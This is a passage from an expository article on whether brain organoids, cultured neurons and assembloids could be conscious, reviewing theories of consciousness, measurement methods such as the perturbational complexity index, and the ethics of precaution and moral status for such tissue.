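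### A culture wired to a conventional computer

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2015 that conventional computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. In their view, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and each transistor in an ordinary processor interacts with only a few others. They concluded that a computer simulating a person's brain in full detail would behave like that person but experience almost nothing.

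The theory includes a rule of exclusion: when several overlapping systems have a positive Φ, only the one with the highest value is conscious. The Pong culture and its computer form a loop, but they are linked only by eight stimulating electrodes going into the culture and two spike counts coming out. Cutting such a thin link would change little, so the combined system would have a low Φ. Any conscious system would therefore lie inside the tissue, and the computer would be outside it. If small clusters of neurons were much better integrated than the culture as a whole, each cluster would count as a separate conscious system.

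Playing the game then doesn't directly affect whether the tissue is conscious. If another culture received a recording of the playing culture's pulses, and went through the same internal states with the same connections, it would have the same Φ. Playing could have an effect only indirectly, by changing the synapses.

The theory also disagrees with both life-based theories and functionalism about which systems are conscious. On this theory, the hypothetical chip with one artificial unit for each neuron would be as conscious as the culture, though not alive, if its units physically affected one another as the neurons do. An ordinary processor that calculated the same signals in software would have almost no consciousness, even though its outputs were identical.

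### Theories that require a more organised brain

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it outcompetes other information and becomes available to all of these systems, so that a person can remember it, talk about it and act on it.

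Montoya and Montoya accept that the Pong culture has a rudimentary motor system and perhaps a minimal form of attention, since its activity follows the ball. But they find too few other systems for a workspace to connect. Wood and colleagues are more optimistic about organoids, arguing that widespread signalling already occurs in them to some extent and that doubts will become harder to justify as this signalling develops.

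A workspace has to make particular information available to systems that use it in different ways. Spreading activity is easy to find in neural tissue, but it does not necessarily do this. In the flat rat cultures that controlled a simulated aircraft, one pulse set off a burst that ran through the whole network, but a burst that makes every neuron fire in the same rhythm carries very little information. During a generalised epileptic seizure, synchronised activity sweeps across both halves of the brain, and the person usually loses consciousness. A better candidate for a workspace would be a set of joined organoids that had learned different tasks, with only one signal at a time reaching all of them.

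Recurrent processing theory requires less. Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist who developed it, holds that a visual signal first travels forward through the brain unconsciously, and that conscious seeing begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Montoya and Montoya conclude that the Pong culture does not qualify as conscious under this theory because the culture has no layers or higher areas. Its neurons do form feedback loops, though, so the answer depends on whether any feedback loop is enough or the loop must connect different stages of perception. Lamme's evidence comes from loops between stages of perception in humans and monkeys.

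Higher-order theories are the least favourable to organoid consciousness. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. To see red consciously, a person's brain must register both the colour and the fact that the person is seeing it. Many supporters place this second representation in the prefrontal cortex. Neurons in a culture respond to one another's signals, but these responses don't represent the signals as perceptions.

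One sign of self-monitoring would be a measure of confidence, such as a second output that the culture might produce without help from the software, strong when its first answer was right and weak when it was wrong. The Pong and pole-balancing experiments did not test for this. Montoya and Montoya still allow for the possibility of a very basic form of consciousness without self-awareness, but that possibility is not based on higher-order theory.

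Midbrain-based theories place the source of experience below the cortex. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children born with almost no cortex who smiled, laughed, and preferred particular people and tunes. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play. Merker argued that structures at the top of the brainstem combine a map of the surroundings with the body's position and the animal's current needs, which lets the animal decide what to do next. He considered this combination the basic form of consciousness. Mark Solms, whose theory of feeling came up in the argument about Pong, also locates feeling in the upper brainstem. Critics reply that children with this condition often have some remaining cortex, and that smiling could occur without experience.

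If Merker is right, a culture of cortical neurons would not be conscious at any size. Midbrain organoids, which laboratories already grow to study Parkinson's disease, would be more relevant. They contain the right kinds of cell, but they lack the layered maps of a real midbrain and have no body to control. Most ethical discussion has concerned cortical organoids, so it may have focused on the wrong tissue.

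### Organoid rhythms and premature infants

The best-known evidence about organoid activity comes from *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network* (2019), a study from the University of California, San Diego. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues placed human cortical organoids in eight wells, each with 64 electrodes, and recorded from them every week for ten months.

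At two months the organoids were mostly silent, with a short burst of synchronised firing about every 20 seconds. From four months a second peak followed each burst after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and by six months the bursts pulsed two or three times a second. The gaps between bursts also became less regular. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose from nearly 0, which means the bursts were almost evenly spaced, to about 1, which is typical of events that occur at random.

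These rhythms depended on synaptic signalling. A drug that blocks the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA removed the later pulses but left the initial burst. Balls of neurons without an organoid's structure did not produce the pulses.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In very premature babies, this activity also alternates between quiet periods and bursts. Using public EEG recordings from 39 infants, taken between 24 and 38 weeks after the mother's last period, Trujillo and colleagues trained a regression model to estimate an infant's age from 12 features of the recording, most of them related to the timing of bursts. They then applied the model, unchanged, to the organoids.

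The program's age estimates were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks. After that, the average estimate followed their real age fairly well, though individual estimates varied widely. The estimates showed no significant upward trend in flat cultures of human neurons, mouse neurons or cells from fetal brains. This is good evidence that some features of early brain activity develop on a genetic timetable, without a body or senses.

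The result is much weaker evidence that an organoid's activity resembles a baby's overall. The public data listed 23 features, and the team left out 11 that they could not sensibly compare, because a skull blurs the brain's signals and an electrode dish doesn't. Some of the remaining 12 developed differently in organoids and infants. For example, bursts became more frequent with age in both groups, but their typical length followed different trends. The program also returned an age for every recording, even if the recording was nothing like an infant's.

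The maturity of the tissue is uncertain too. *Regional specification and complementation with non-neuroectodermal cells in human brain organoids*, a review, reports that gene activity in six-month-old organoids roughly matches that of a fetal brain 16 to 21 weeks after conception. The youngest infants in the EEG data were about 22 weeks past conception, and the review puts the beginning of consciousness at around 24 weeks. But *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* cites work in which organoids two and a half months old resembled a brain of 19 to 24 weeks. An organoid's estimated age can vary with the protocol and the genes used.

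Wood and colleagues write that organoid activity closely mirrors the EEG of premature infants, which is more than Trujillo and colleagues' experiment showed. Trujillo and colleagues say they do not claim that organoids are functionally equivalent to a newborn or adult cortex. A 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, also treats these rhythms as immature and simplified.

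A closer match between organoid activity and the EEG of preterm infants would still not show whether organoids are conscious, because nobody knows whether infants at this stage are. The silent gaps in the infants' EEG disappear as they approach full term. In adults, bursts of activity separated by silence usually indicate deep anaesthesia or coma.

### A pain pathway in a dish

The four-part assembloid from 2025 resembles the circuitry of pain more closely than any other assembloid. Ji-il Kim, Sergiu Pașca and others at Stanford University grew separate organoids to model sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex, then joined them in a row about a centimetre long, containing nearly 4 million cells. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

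When the team applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, the sensory neurons responded and activity then spread along the chain. The team also altered the gene for the sodium channel NaV1.7. People who lack this channel can't feel pain, and people with an overactive version can suffer extreme pain. Removing the channel disrupted the synchrony between the four parts, while an overactive version made them synchronise too much.

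The assembloid therefore has nociception, which the Pong culture lacks. The gene's known effects in people depend on the rest of their nervous systems, so they don't show that the assembloid feels pain, even though it is the device for which the inference from nociception to pain is most tempting. Pașca has said that it doesn't feel pain, because the signals would need further processing by other parts of the brain to become unpleasant. Pain asymbolia supports his view, since people with the condition recognise pain but don't mind it.

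Simpler circuits already show some of the changes that accompany chronic pain. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory-grown pain circuits, describes a device in which mouse sensory neurons formed synapses with neurons from the part of the spinal cord that receives pain signals. After researchers cut the sensory neurons' fibres, stimulation made the spinal neurons fire more than before. A change like this could make an injury hurt more in an animal, but here it occurred between two kinds of cell with no brain involved, so increased sensitivity after an injury isn't good evidence of feeling either.

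Whether the assembloid is a plausible candidate for consciousness depends on the theory. Global workspace theory gives little reason for concern, because the assembloid is mainly a relay with one source of input. It also lacks the midbrain hub that Merker considers necessary for consciousness. It is a better candidate under recurrent processing theory if its cortical part sends signals back to its thalamic part, as the cortex does in a real brain. *Recreating the human brain* describes other assembloids built around such connections, one joining thalamic and cortical tissue and another joining the cortex to the striatum, a region involved in motivation and choosing actions.

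Some groups are trying to include more parts of the brain in a single organoid. In 2025 Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University reported an organoid that combined tissue from the cerebrum, the midbrain and hindbrain, and early blood vessels. According to the university, it had 6 to 7 million neurons and about 80% of the cell types found in a 40-day-old fetal brain. A fetus of that age has hardly begun to form a cortex, so an organoid can have the right cell types and still lack almost all the structures that any of these theories requires. Even so, combining cortical and midbrain tissue in one organoid brings it closer to meeting the requirements of several theories at once.

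### Why the number of neurons settles little

Comparisons with animals usually rely on neuron counts. The Asilomar report gives a figure of one to two million neurons for the larger organoids, about as many as a bee has. Wood and colleagues give a typical figure of tens of millions, which would be closer to the roughly 70 million in a whole mouse brain. Their figure is hard to reconcile with most other estimates, including the one for Kathuria's multi-region organoid.

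Even an exact neuron count would be a poor guide to consciousness. About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. They walk and speak clumsily but are plainly conscious. Losing far fewer cells in the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. The human gut contains more than 100 million neurons, far more than any organoid, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences.

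The arrangement of neurons matters more than their number. A bee's million neurons connect thousands of facets in its eyes to regions that store memories, track its heading and control its wings. Bees learn which flowers to visit and find their way home. An organoid with the same number of neurons has no such specialised regions, and according to *From Brain Organoids to Networking Assembloids*, even the layers of its cortex are incomplete because neurons that belong in different layers mix together. Scientists disagree about whether bees are conscious, so even if an organoid matched a bee's brain perfectly, it would still be uncertain whether the organoid was conscious.

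The number of neurons in a tissue limits how complex its circuits can be. A thousand neurons can't reproduce the circuits of a mouse's cortex, which has about 14 million neurons. More neurons make more kinds of organisation possible, but researchers still have to show that the tissue has them.

### The perturbational complexity index

A direct measure of consciousness would make the choice between theories less pressing. The most promising one is the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and others introduced in 2013. Massimini has compared the method to knocking on the brain and listening to the echo. It works as follows:

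1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and EEG electrodes record the response for about a third of a second. The researchers repeat this a few hundred times and average the results.
2. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the response.
3. For each place and each moment, the program writes 1 if activity was significantly above its level before the pulse, and 0 if it wasn't. The result is a large grid of ones and zeros.
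4. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. A formula adjusts this number for the size of the grid and the share of ones.

The formula is

PCI = c log₂ L ÷ [L × H(p)],

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, p is the share of ones and H is the entropy formula from the Pong experiment. Suppose that there are 60 places and 300 moments, so L is 18,000, and that a fifth of the entries are ones. If the program needs 460 patterns, the index is about 0.5. If it needs 184, the index is about 0.2.

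A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied. Here are three possible responses at four places over four moments:

| Place | Local response | Uniform response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 2 | 0000 | 1010 | 0110 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 4 | 0000 | 1010 | 0011 |

The local response stays where the pulse landed, and the uniform response repeats one pattern everywhere, so both have short descriptions. The varied response contains as many ones as the uniform response but needs a longer description. The index reflects Tononi's two requirements, unity and variety, but does not measure Φ.

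In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people whose reports could establish whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, including some who woke and described dreams. Others were patients with brain injuries who could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The team then measured 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show brief or inconsistent signs of awareness, and 36 of them scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no signs of awareness but might still have been conscious.

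Lavazza and Massimini (2018) proposed using the index on organoids, and argued that integrated information theory suits them because it allows for degrees of consciousness. An experimenter would replace the magnetic pulse with an electrical one and the EEG with an electrode array. In 2018 a team that included Massimini tested a similar method on slices of ferret cortex. The slices' responses were simple during slow waves and became more complex when drugs imitated the brain's arousal chemicals. The method can therefore measure complexity in isolated tissue.

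It is unclear whether the perturbational complexity index can measure consciousness in organoids or cultured neurons. Its cutoff of 0.31 applies to a particular arrangement of coil and electrodes on a human head, and a different number of recording sites could change the score for the same tissue. Researchers could adjust the calculation to correct for this, but they can't check the cutoff against reports of experience, as they did with people.

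A pregnancy test illustrates the difficulty. It detects a hormone and is extremely reliable in the women it was designed for. Some testicular tumours produce the same hormone, so a man with such a tumour can test positive. The test has correctly detected the hormone, but in him the hormone doesn't indicate pregnancy. Similarly, high complexity may indicate consciousness in human brains because these brains already have whatever else consciousness requires. In their 2022 commentary, which used blindsight to separate responding from experience, Kagan and colleagues also objected to the measures that others had proposed for organoids.

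The index could still be useful for comparisons. If an organoid's responses became steadily more complex as it matured, or suddenly more complex when researchers added thalamic tissue, that would be a reason to examine it more closely. A low score would be mildly reassuring, especially to supporters of integrated information theory, but 2 of the 38 minimally conscious patients also scored low.

### Islands of awareness

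Isolated tissue might have a kind of consciousness that Bayne, Seth and Massimini named an "island of awareness" in 2020. It is a stream of experience that neither the outside world nor the body can influence, and that can't produce any behaviour. They discussed three possible cases: organoids, brains kept working outside the body, and parts of a human brain that surgeons have disconnected. The disconnected parts are the most informative, because they once belonged to a conscious person's brain.

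In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect one half of the brain from the rest of the nervous system but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patients are usually children whose severe epilepsy starts in that half and doesn't respond to drugs. The patient remains conscious, with the other half in control. The isolated half can't receive signals, except sometimes from the nose, and can't move anything. If it had experiences, the patient could not report them.

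*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings from 10 children before the operation and about 7 to 35 months after it. The operation disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back and side of the brain in the other three. All were awake during the recordings, and the analysis excluded epileptic activity.

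The researchers' main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If power P follows

P(f) ∝ f^β,

then β is the exponent. With β at −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. With β at −3, it cuts it to an eighth, so slow waves dominate more. Steeper slopes usually accompany deep sleep and anaesthesia.

In all 10 children, the slope in the isolated cortex became steeper after surgery, while the slope on the connected side did not change significantly. Compared with recordings of 44 other children awake and asleep, the slope in the isolated cortex fell between those of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the slope on the connected side resembled wakefulness. One half of the brain had remained in a sleep-like state for months or years, even when the child was awake.

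The connected hemisphere stayed awake even though it had also lost its links to the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues therefore infer that the slow waves came mainly from losing input from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex active. The waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and they lacked sleep spindles, the brief rhythmic bursts that the thalamus generates.

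The team cautiously concludes that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none. Slow waves do not prove this, because some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are awake and responsive despite very strong slow waves. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported some experience about 30% of the time. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area with more wakeful activity.

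Brain scans seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers. The default-mode network is a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. In the eight isolated hemispheres with little enough damage to analyse, activity in parts of this network still rose and fell together, as it did in the volunteers. Activity in the network normally falls as activity in other regions rises, and vice versa, but this pattern was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

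Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and say this condition is met. But Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, and can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. If so, it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In an earlier scanning study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. They examined two children and found that the isolated side most resembled the brains of minimally conscious patients.

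The scans and the EEG recordings can both be correct. Scans track slow changes in blood oxygen over several minutes and mostly show which regions are linked, while EEG tracks activity within each second. The links between regions could survive while the cortex stayed in a sleep-like rhythm. The EEG evidence is more relevant to whether the tissue is awake, since doctors already use EEG to judge the depth of sleep and anaesthesia. Bauer and colleagues suggest measuring the perturbational complexity index in isolated hemispheres. The results would be easier to interpret than in an organoid, because the tissue is human cortex that developed normally enough to be part of a conscious brain.

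These findings are a reason to doubt that cortical organoids are conscious. An isolated hemisphere has billions of neurons, mature layers, a blood supply and years of past interaction with the world, so Croxford and Bayne's embodiment argument doesn't rule out that it is conscious. If even that much cortex falls into a sleep-like state without the thalamus and brainstem, a few million immature cortical neurons are unlikely to avoid one. The doubt applies less to assembloids that contain thalamic or brainstem tissue, or to cultures that receive arousal chemicals in their fluid. The ferret slices showed that chemicals alone can move isolated cortex out of its slow rhythm.

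Restored pig brains are almost the opposite case, with the whole structure intact but no organised activity. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and others at Yale University reported an experiment on the brains of 32 pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected the brains to a machine that pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the blood vessels for six hours. The vessels responded to drugs, cells consumed oxygen and sugar, and the tissue decayed much less than in untreated brains. When the team cut slices from the restored brains and washed them, individual neurons could still fire.

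The team never detected the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies consciousness, and had not wanted to. The fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural firing, and the team was ready to use anaesthetic and cooling if organised activity appeared.

The experiment shows that a brain's cells can be alive, supplied with oxygen and correctly arranged while the brain as a whole is inactive. Workspace, recurrent processing and higher-order theories all require activity, so they imply that such a brain is not conscious. Similarly, a report that an organoid is healthy, or even that it has the right structure, is not enough to show that it is conscious.

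The lack of coordinated activity doesn't show that a restored brain could never be conscious. The drug may have prevented that activity, or the hours without oxygen may have done damage that no fluid could repair. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. If somebody left out the drug and coordinated activity returned, the brain would be a far stronger candidate for consciousness than any organoid, because it would have a cortex, a thalamus and a midbrain, connected as they were when the pig was alive.

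## Moral status and precaution when sentience is uncertain

No theory or measurement can yet settle whether a given organoid feels anything, but laboratories still have to decide how to treat it. That decision depends largely on whether the organoid has moral status, that is, whether people should take its interests into account for its own sake. A dog has moral status because kicking it is wrong for the harm it does to the dog. A parked car doesn't, because scratching it is wrong only for the harm it does to the owner.

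### Grounds for protecting neural tissue

Sentience is the least controversial ground for moral status, since anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) set their first moral threshold at consciousness, because that is when an organoid could first suffer. They add that suffering need not involve pain. The brain has no pain receptors, but a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation.

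Higher cognitive capacities may add to a being's moral status. A creature that thinks of itself as existing over time can have plans, so even a painless death harms it. Many philosophers reserve personhood, and the strongest rights against harm, for beings with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. Koplin and Savulescu think organoids are unlikely to develop these capacities without meaningful contact with the world. They conclude that some experiments on a conscious organoid could be permissible, just as many people believe some experiments on mice are permissible.

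Human origin is a third possible ground. Milford and colleagues list three considerations behind the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit on British embryo research: human origin, the potential to feel pain, and the potential to become an individual human being. They apply these to DishBrain and suggest that a culture of human neurons arguably meets the first two. But its potential to feel pain is the point in dispute, and human origin alone is weak support, since a blood sample has it too. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, doubts that human cells would make an organoid's experience resemble a person's, because an organoid has no body and no comparable senses.

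Using donated cells against the donor's wishes may wrong the donor, much as scratching a car wrongs its owner, but this gives the organoid no moral status of its own. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that organoids can live for 1,000 days or more. In that time, a disease study could turn into a commercial project that the donor would have refused.

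An organoid that feels nothing would have moral status if human origin were enough to confer it. Either way, it would be protected indirectly through its donor. Any cognitive capacities it had would protect it only if such capacities matter even without feelings. An organoid that was conscious but had no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, like Chalmers's Vulcans, is a borderline case. Koplin and Savulescu's limits would cover it, but a rule based on sentience would not. No current device is known to have advanced cognitive capacities, so the case for protecting the tissue for its own sake rests mostly on the chance that it is sentient.

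### Which theories deserve a hearing

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. It originally meant that governments shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious or irreversible damage, as *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* explains. The philosopher Jonathan Birch adapted it first to animals and then to organoids.

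Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, argues that scientists who disagree about the basis of sentience can still agree on which views to take seriously. He lists five, from the most restrictive to the most inclusive:

1. Sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates.
2. Sentience requires the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so only mammals have it.
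3. Mammals need a neocortex to be sentient, but other animals, such as birds, can manage with different structures that do similar work.
4. Mechanisms centred on the midbrain are enough for a minimal form of sentience, but only vertebrates have it.
5. Midbrain mechanisms are enough, and other structures can do the same work, such as the central complex of an insect's brain.

For practical decisions, Birch sets aside views outside this range. One is that sentience requires language, which is hard to defend because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. Another is that a spinal cord can be sentient by itself. He also excludes the full version of integrated information theory, which implies that even a kidney organoid would have some form of consciousness. He thinks the evidence for these views is too weak to guide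 serious decisions, though he doesn't claim they are certainly false.

A system is a sentience candidate, in Birch's sense, if the evidence meets two conditions:

- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy that affects the system.
- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

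Birch acknowledges that calling something "irresponsible to ignore" is partly a value judgement. A bee is a candidate because the fifth view makes its sentience a realistic possibility. None of the five views allows for sentience in a patient whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working, so such a patient is not a candidate. This agreement helps explain why the law lets doctors remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead.

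Birch considers it reckless or negligent to risk making a candidate for sentience suffer without asking which precautions would be proportionate. People may disagree about the answer, but they have to reach a decision eventually.

### The brainstem rule

All five views imply, for different reasons, that a human being can't be sentient without a working brainstem. On midbrain theories such as Merker's, the top of the brainstem helps to produce experience. Theorists who favour the cortex usually treat the brainstem as necessary for experience but not as part of what produces it.

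Birch bases his main proposal on this agreement. Under it, an organoid is a sentience candidate, however small, if it develops or connects to a functioning brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial system that did the same job as the brainstem would also count. Meeting this condition is sufficient but not necessary for being a candidate, and a candidate might still feel nothing.

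Life-based theorists could object that an organoid with a functioning brainstem is not an organism with needs of its own. Birch accepts that people should start out sceptical about sentience in isolated tissue, but he thinks nobody can be confident that removing the rest of an animal's body would end its sentience if its brainstem kept working normally. The organoid would resemble what was left of that animal, although scientists would have built it from cells.

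He also argues that an organoid could be harmed even if it has no pain receptors. People who have lost a limb can feel pain that seems to come from it, so the brain's pain mechanisms can become active without the usual input. If an organoid developed similar pathways, its environment might trigger them unpredictably.

### Other thresholds

*Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (Birch and Browning, 2020) had earlier proposed a lower threshold. It recommended regulating research on any organoid with structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for conscious experience according to a "serious and credible" theory. Its warning signs were a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a temporary layer of the fetal brain where fibres from the thalamus first arrive).

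Koplin and Savulescu base their limits on fetal development. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at around 25 weeks of pregnancy, but Koplin and Savulescu choose 20 weeks to allow for uncertainty. They propose three levels of protection:

- **Below the equivalent of 20 weeks**, the ordinary rules for stem cells and human tissue are enough.
- **From 20 weeks**, the expected benefits must outweigh the possible harm, and researchers must show that non-conscious tissue wouldn't do. They must also use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the study needs. Severe long-term suffering is acceptable only for critically important research.
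- **If advanced cognition is possible**, researchers must also test for it and meet any needs that come with it, perhaps including stimulation or company.

Koplin and Savulescu suggest that gene editing might even reduce an organoid's capacity to suffer.

The 20-week limit is hard to apply because reviewers disagree about which stage of fetal development today's organoids match, and by some estimates they have already reached the limit. But Koplin and Savulescu are referring to physical structure, and no organoid has the structure of a whole 20-week fetal brain.

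Birch and Browning object that nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient. Some researchers have proposed treating fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks. Birch and Browning would rather look for signs of sentience in organoids directly and use the results to improve policy on fetuses. Applying the results to fetuses is optimistic, because organoids can't report experiences that researchers could check a proposed sign against.

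Lavazza and Massimini hoped to avoid these comparisons by measuring the complexity of an organoid's responses. They reasonably held that even "a glimpse of sensibility" would make an ethical discussion necessary. They also suggested that an entity with the potential for thought might aspire to be a person, whom nobody may treat as a mere means. That is a much bigger claim, since a mouse shows far more than a glimpse of sensibility and few people consider it a potential person.

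### Three devices compared

| Test | Flat culture on a CL1 | Cortical organoid | Four-part pain assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's brainstem rule | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Birch and Browning's warning signs | None | Possibly a subplate | A thalamic part |
| Koplin and Savulescu's 20 weeks | No comparable fetal structure | Disputed | Disputed |
| Lavazza and Massimini's measurement | No validated cutoff | No validated cutoff | No validated cutoff |

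A flat culture on a CL1 is a poor candidate for sentience under Birch's criteria. It has no brainstem, and nobody knows what would be good or bad for it apart from damage to its cells, so it is hard to see how anyone could design precautions for any feelings it had. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, by Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, describes typical organoids as having fewer than 100,000 neurons. A CL1 holds more, but that doesn't make its culture a better candidate, because Birch thinks organisation matters more than size.

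The clause about artificial brainstems could complicate the verdict on the CL1. An engineer could give the culture a daily cycle by programming the device to stimulate it only during the day. But a timer doesn't regulate arousal as a brainstem does, by responding to the state of the brain and body. Birch would have more reason for concern if the software monitored the culture's activity and adjusted its arousal accordingly. His paper doesn't specify how closely a device would have to imitate a brainstem.

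A cortical organoid also lacks a brainstem, but Birch calls the rhythms that Trujillo and colleagues recorded "a wake-up call" about the ethics of this research.

The assembloid is the hardest of the three to classify. Its spinal part also resembles the hindbrain, according to *Advances in patient-derived brain organoid models and emerging ethical questions* (2026), and the hindbrain contains the lower brainstem. But the assembloid has no midbrain part, and its makers haven't reported sleep-wake cycles, so it doesn't meet the brainstem rule. It does have a thalamic part, which is one of Birch and Browning's warning signs, so the two proposals give different answers even though they share an author. The multi-region organoid from Johns Hopkins comes closer to Birch's threshold, but nobody has shown that it has a functioning brainstem.

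### Consistency with animal research

Birch insists that society treat organoids and laboratory animals consistently, partly because organoids might replace many of the animals. Suppose a researcher could study a brain disease in either mice, which are almost certainly sentient, or organoids, which are only candidates for sentience. A law that allowed the mouse study but banned the organoid study would protect the organoids at the expense of the mice, which are more likely to suffer.

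Birch and Browning propose extending animal-research law to organoids that show warning signs. Under Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, scientists need a licence for work that may cause suffering, and an ethical review has to weigh the harms against the benefits. They also have to consider the "three Rs": replacing animals where possible, reducing the number used, and refining procedures to limit suffering. For an organoid, replacement could mean using a simpler one without brainstem tissue.

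Refinement is harder to apply. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, a paper on consent and consciousness, notes that it may be unclear how to reduce an organoid's suffering or compare it with an animal's. The British act covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not insects. If Parliament protected organoids because they were sentience candidates, it would need a reason not to protect insects such as bees in order to be consistent.

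Birch considers two responses if a type of organoid becomes a candidate for sentience. One is to ban making that type, temporarily or indefinitely, while still allowing the use of simpler organoids. The other is to allow the research under a licence. In his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he treats a precaution as proportionate if it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks. A ban on all organoid research would fail the last two tests.

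Other ethicists want stronger precautions. Takuya Niikawa, Tsutomu Sawai and their co-authors propose assuming that brain organoids are already conscious. Sawai explains in Neuroscience News' *The Ethics of Research on Conscious Artificial Brains* that neither science nor philosophy can settle the question. This uncertainty is a good reason not to assume that organoids are unconscious, but it doesn't justify treating a simple cortical organoid the same way as one with a working brainstem. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* takes a more moderate position and would extend extra protection only to organoids with plausible signs of sentience.

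### Accepting the risk

McKeown compares researchers to blindfolded players of pin the tail on the donkey, because until scientists know what consciousness requires, they can only guess whether an experiment causes suffering. Deliberately making conscious organoids might help later researchers stay below the threshold for consciousness, but it would create beings that might suffer.

McKeown recommends continuing medical research and accepting the risk, without a rule that work must stop if consciousness appears. He argues that the most useful models may also be the most likely to suffer. For example, researchers can measure a stress hormone in organoids used to study post-traumatic stress disorder, but they learn nothing from this about the distress that makes the disorder so damaging. McKeown admits that his position puts human welfare first and is open to the charge of speciesism, an unjustified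 bias in favour of one's own species.

The argument depends on the value of new treatments, so it offers little support for putting tissue at risk to play *Doom*. It also doesn't show that all guesses are equally good. A doctor who guesses that a brain-dead patient feels nothing has much better evidence than one who guesses the same about a child born without most of their cortex. McKeown relies on a comparison with animal research, but researchers usually need a licence to harm animals, and the licence sets limits. To be consistent, he would have to accept similar limits for organoids that became candidates for sentience.

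### Objections to precaution

Precaution could delay treatments for patients and prolong experiments on animals. Birch and Browning reply that people rarely accept this as a reason to leave animal research unregulated, and that a review can approve a study whose benefits justify the harm. Their reply is a better defence of licensing than of bans. Milford and colleagues go further than licensing and want strict limits on research like DishBrain, including on the number and type of neurons, the uses and the duration, until there is some agreement about consciousness and how to measure it. They would therefore restrict flat cultures now, despite finding no clear evidence of suffering in them.

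Another objection is that any theory, however improbable, could trigger precautions. Birch and Browning's proposal is somewhat open to this objection, because they accept Merker's midbrain theory as sufficient grounds for precautions while calling the evidence for it fairly weak. Birch's list of five views is meant to solve the problem by excluding theories with too little support. But somebody has to choose the list, and supporters of integrated information theory would dispute that theory's exclusion. A stricter rule could require two or more theories to agree. An organoid with both a cortex and a working brainstem might meet even that rule, because it would have what midbrain theories require and the "power cable" that cortical theories require.

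Similarity to a human brain may also be a poor guide to whether an organoid is conscious. Researchers design organoids to resemble the brain in the ways that suit their experiments. A group studying the Zika virus, for instance, concentrates on the forebrain, which the virus damages most, and may gain detail there but lose it in other regions. Organoids therefore needn't become more like whole brains as the technology improves. The boundaries between regions are often blurred, so it may be hard to tell whether a warning sign is present. If consciousness in organoids had a different physical basis from ours, looking for familiar structures could cause false alarms and also miss organoids that are conscious.

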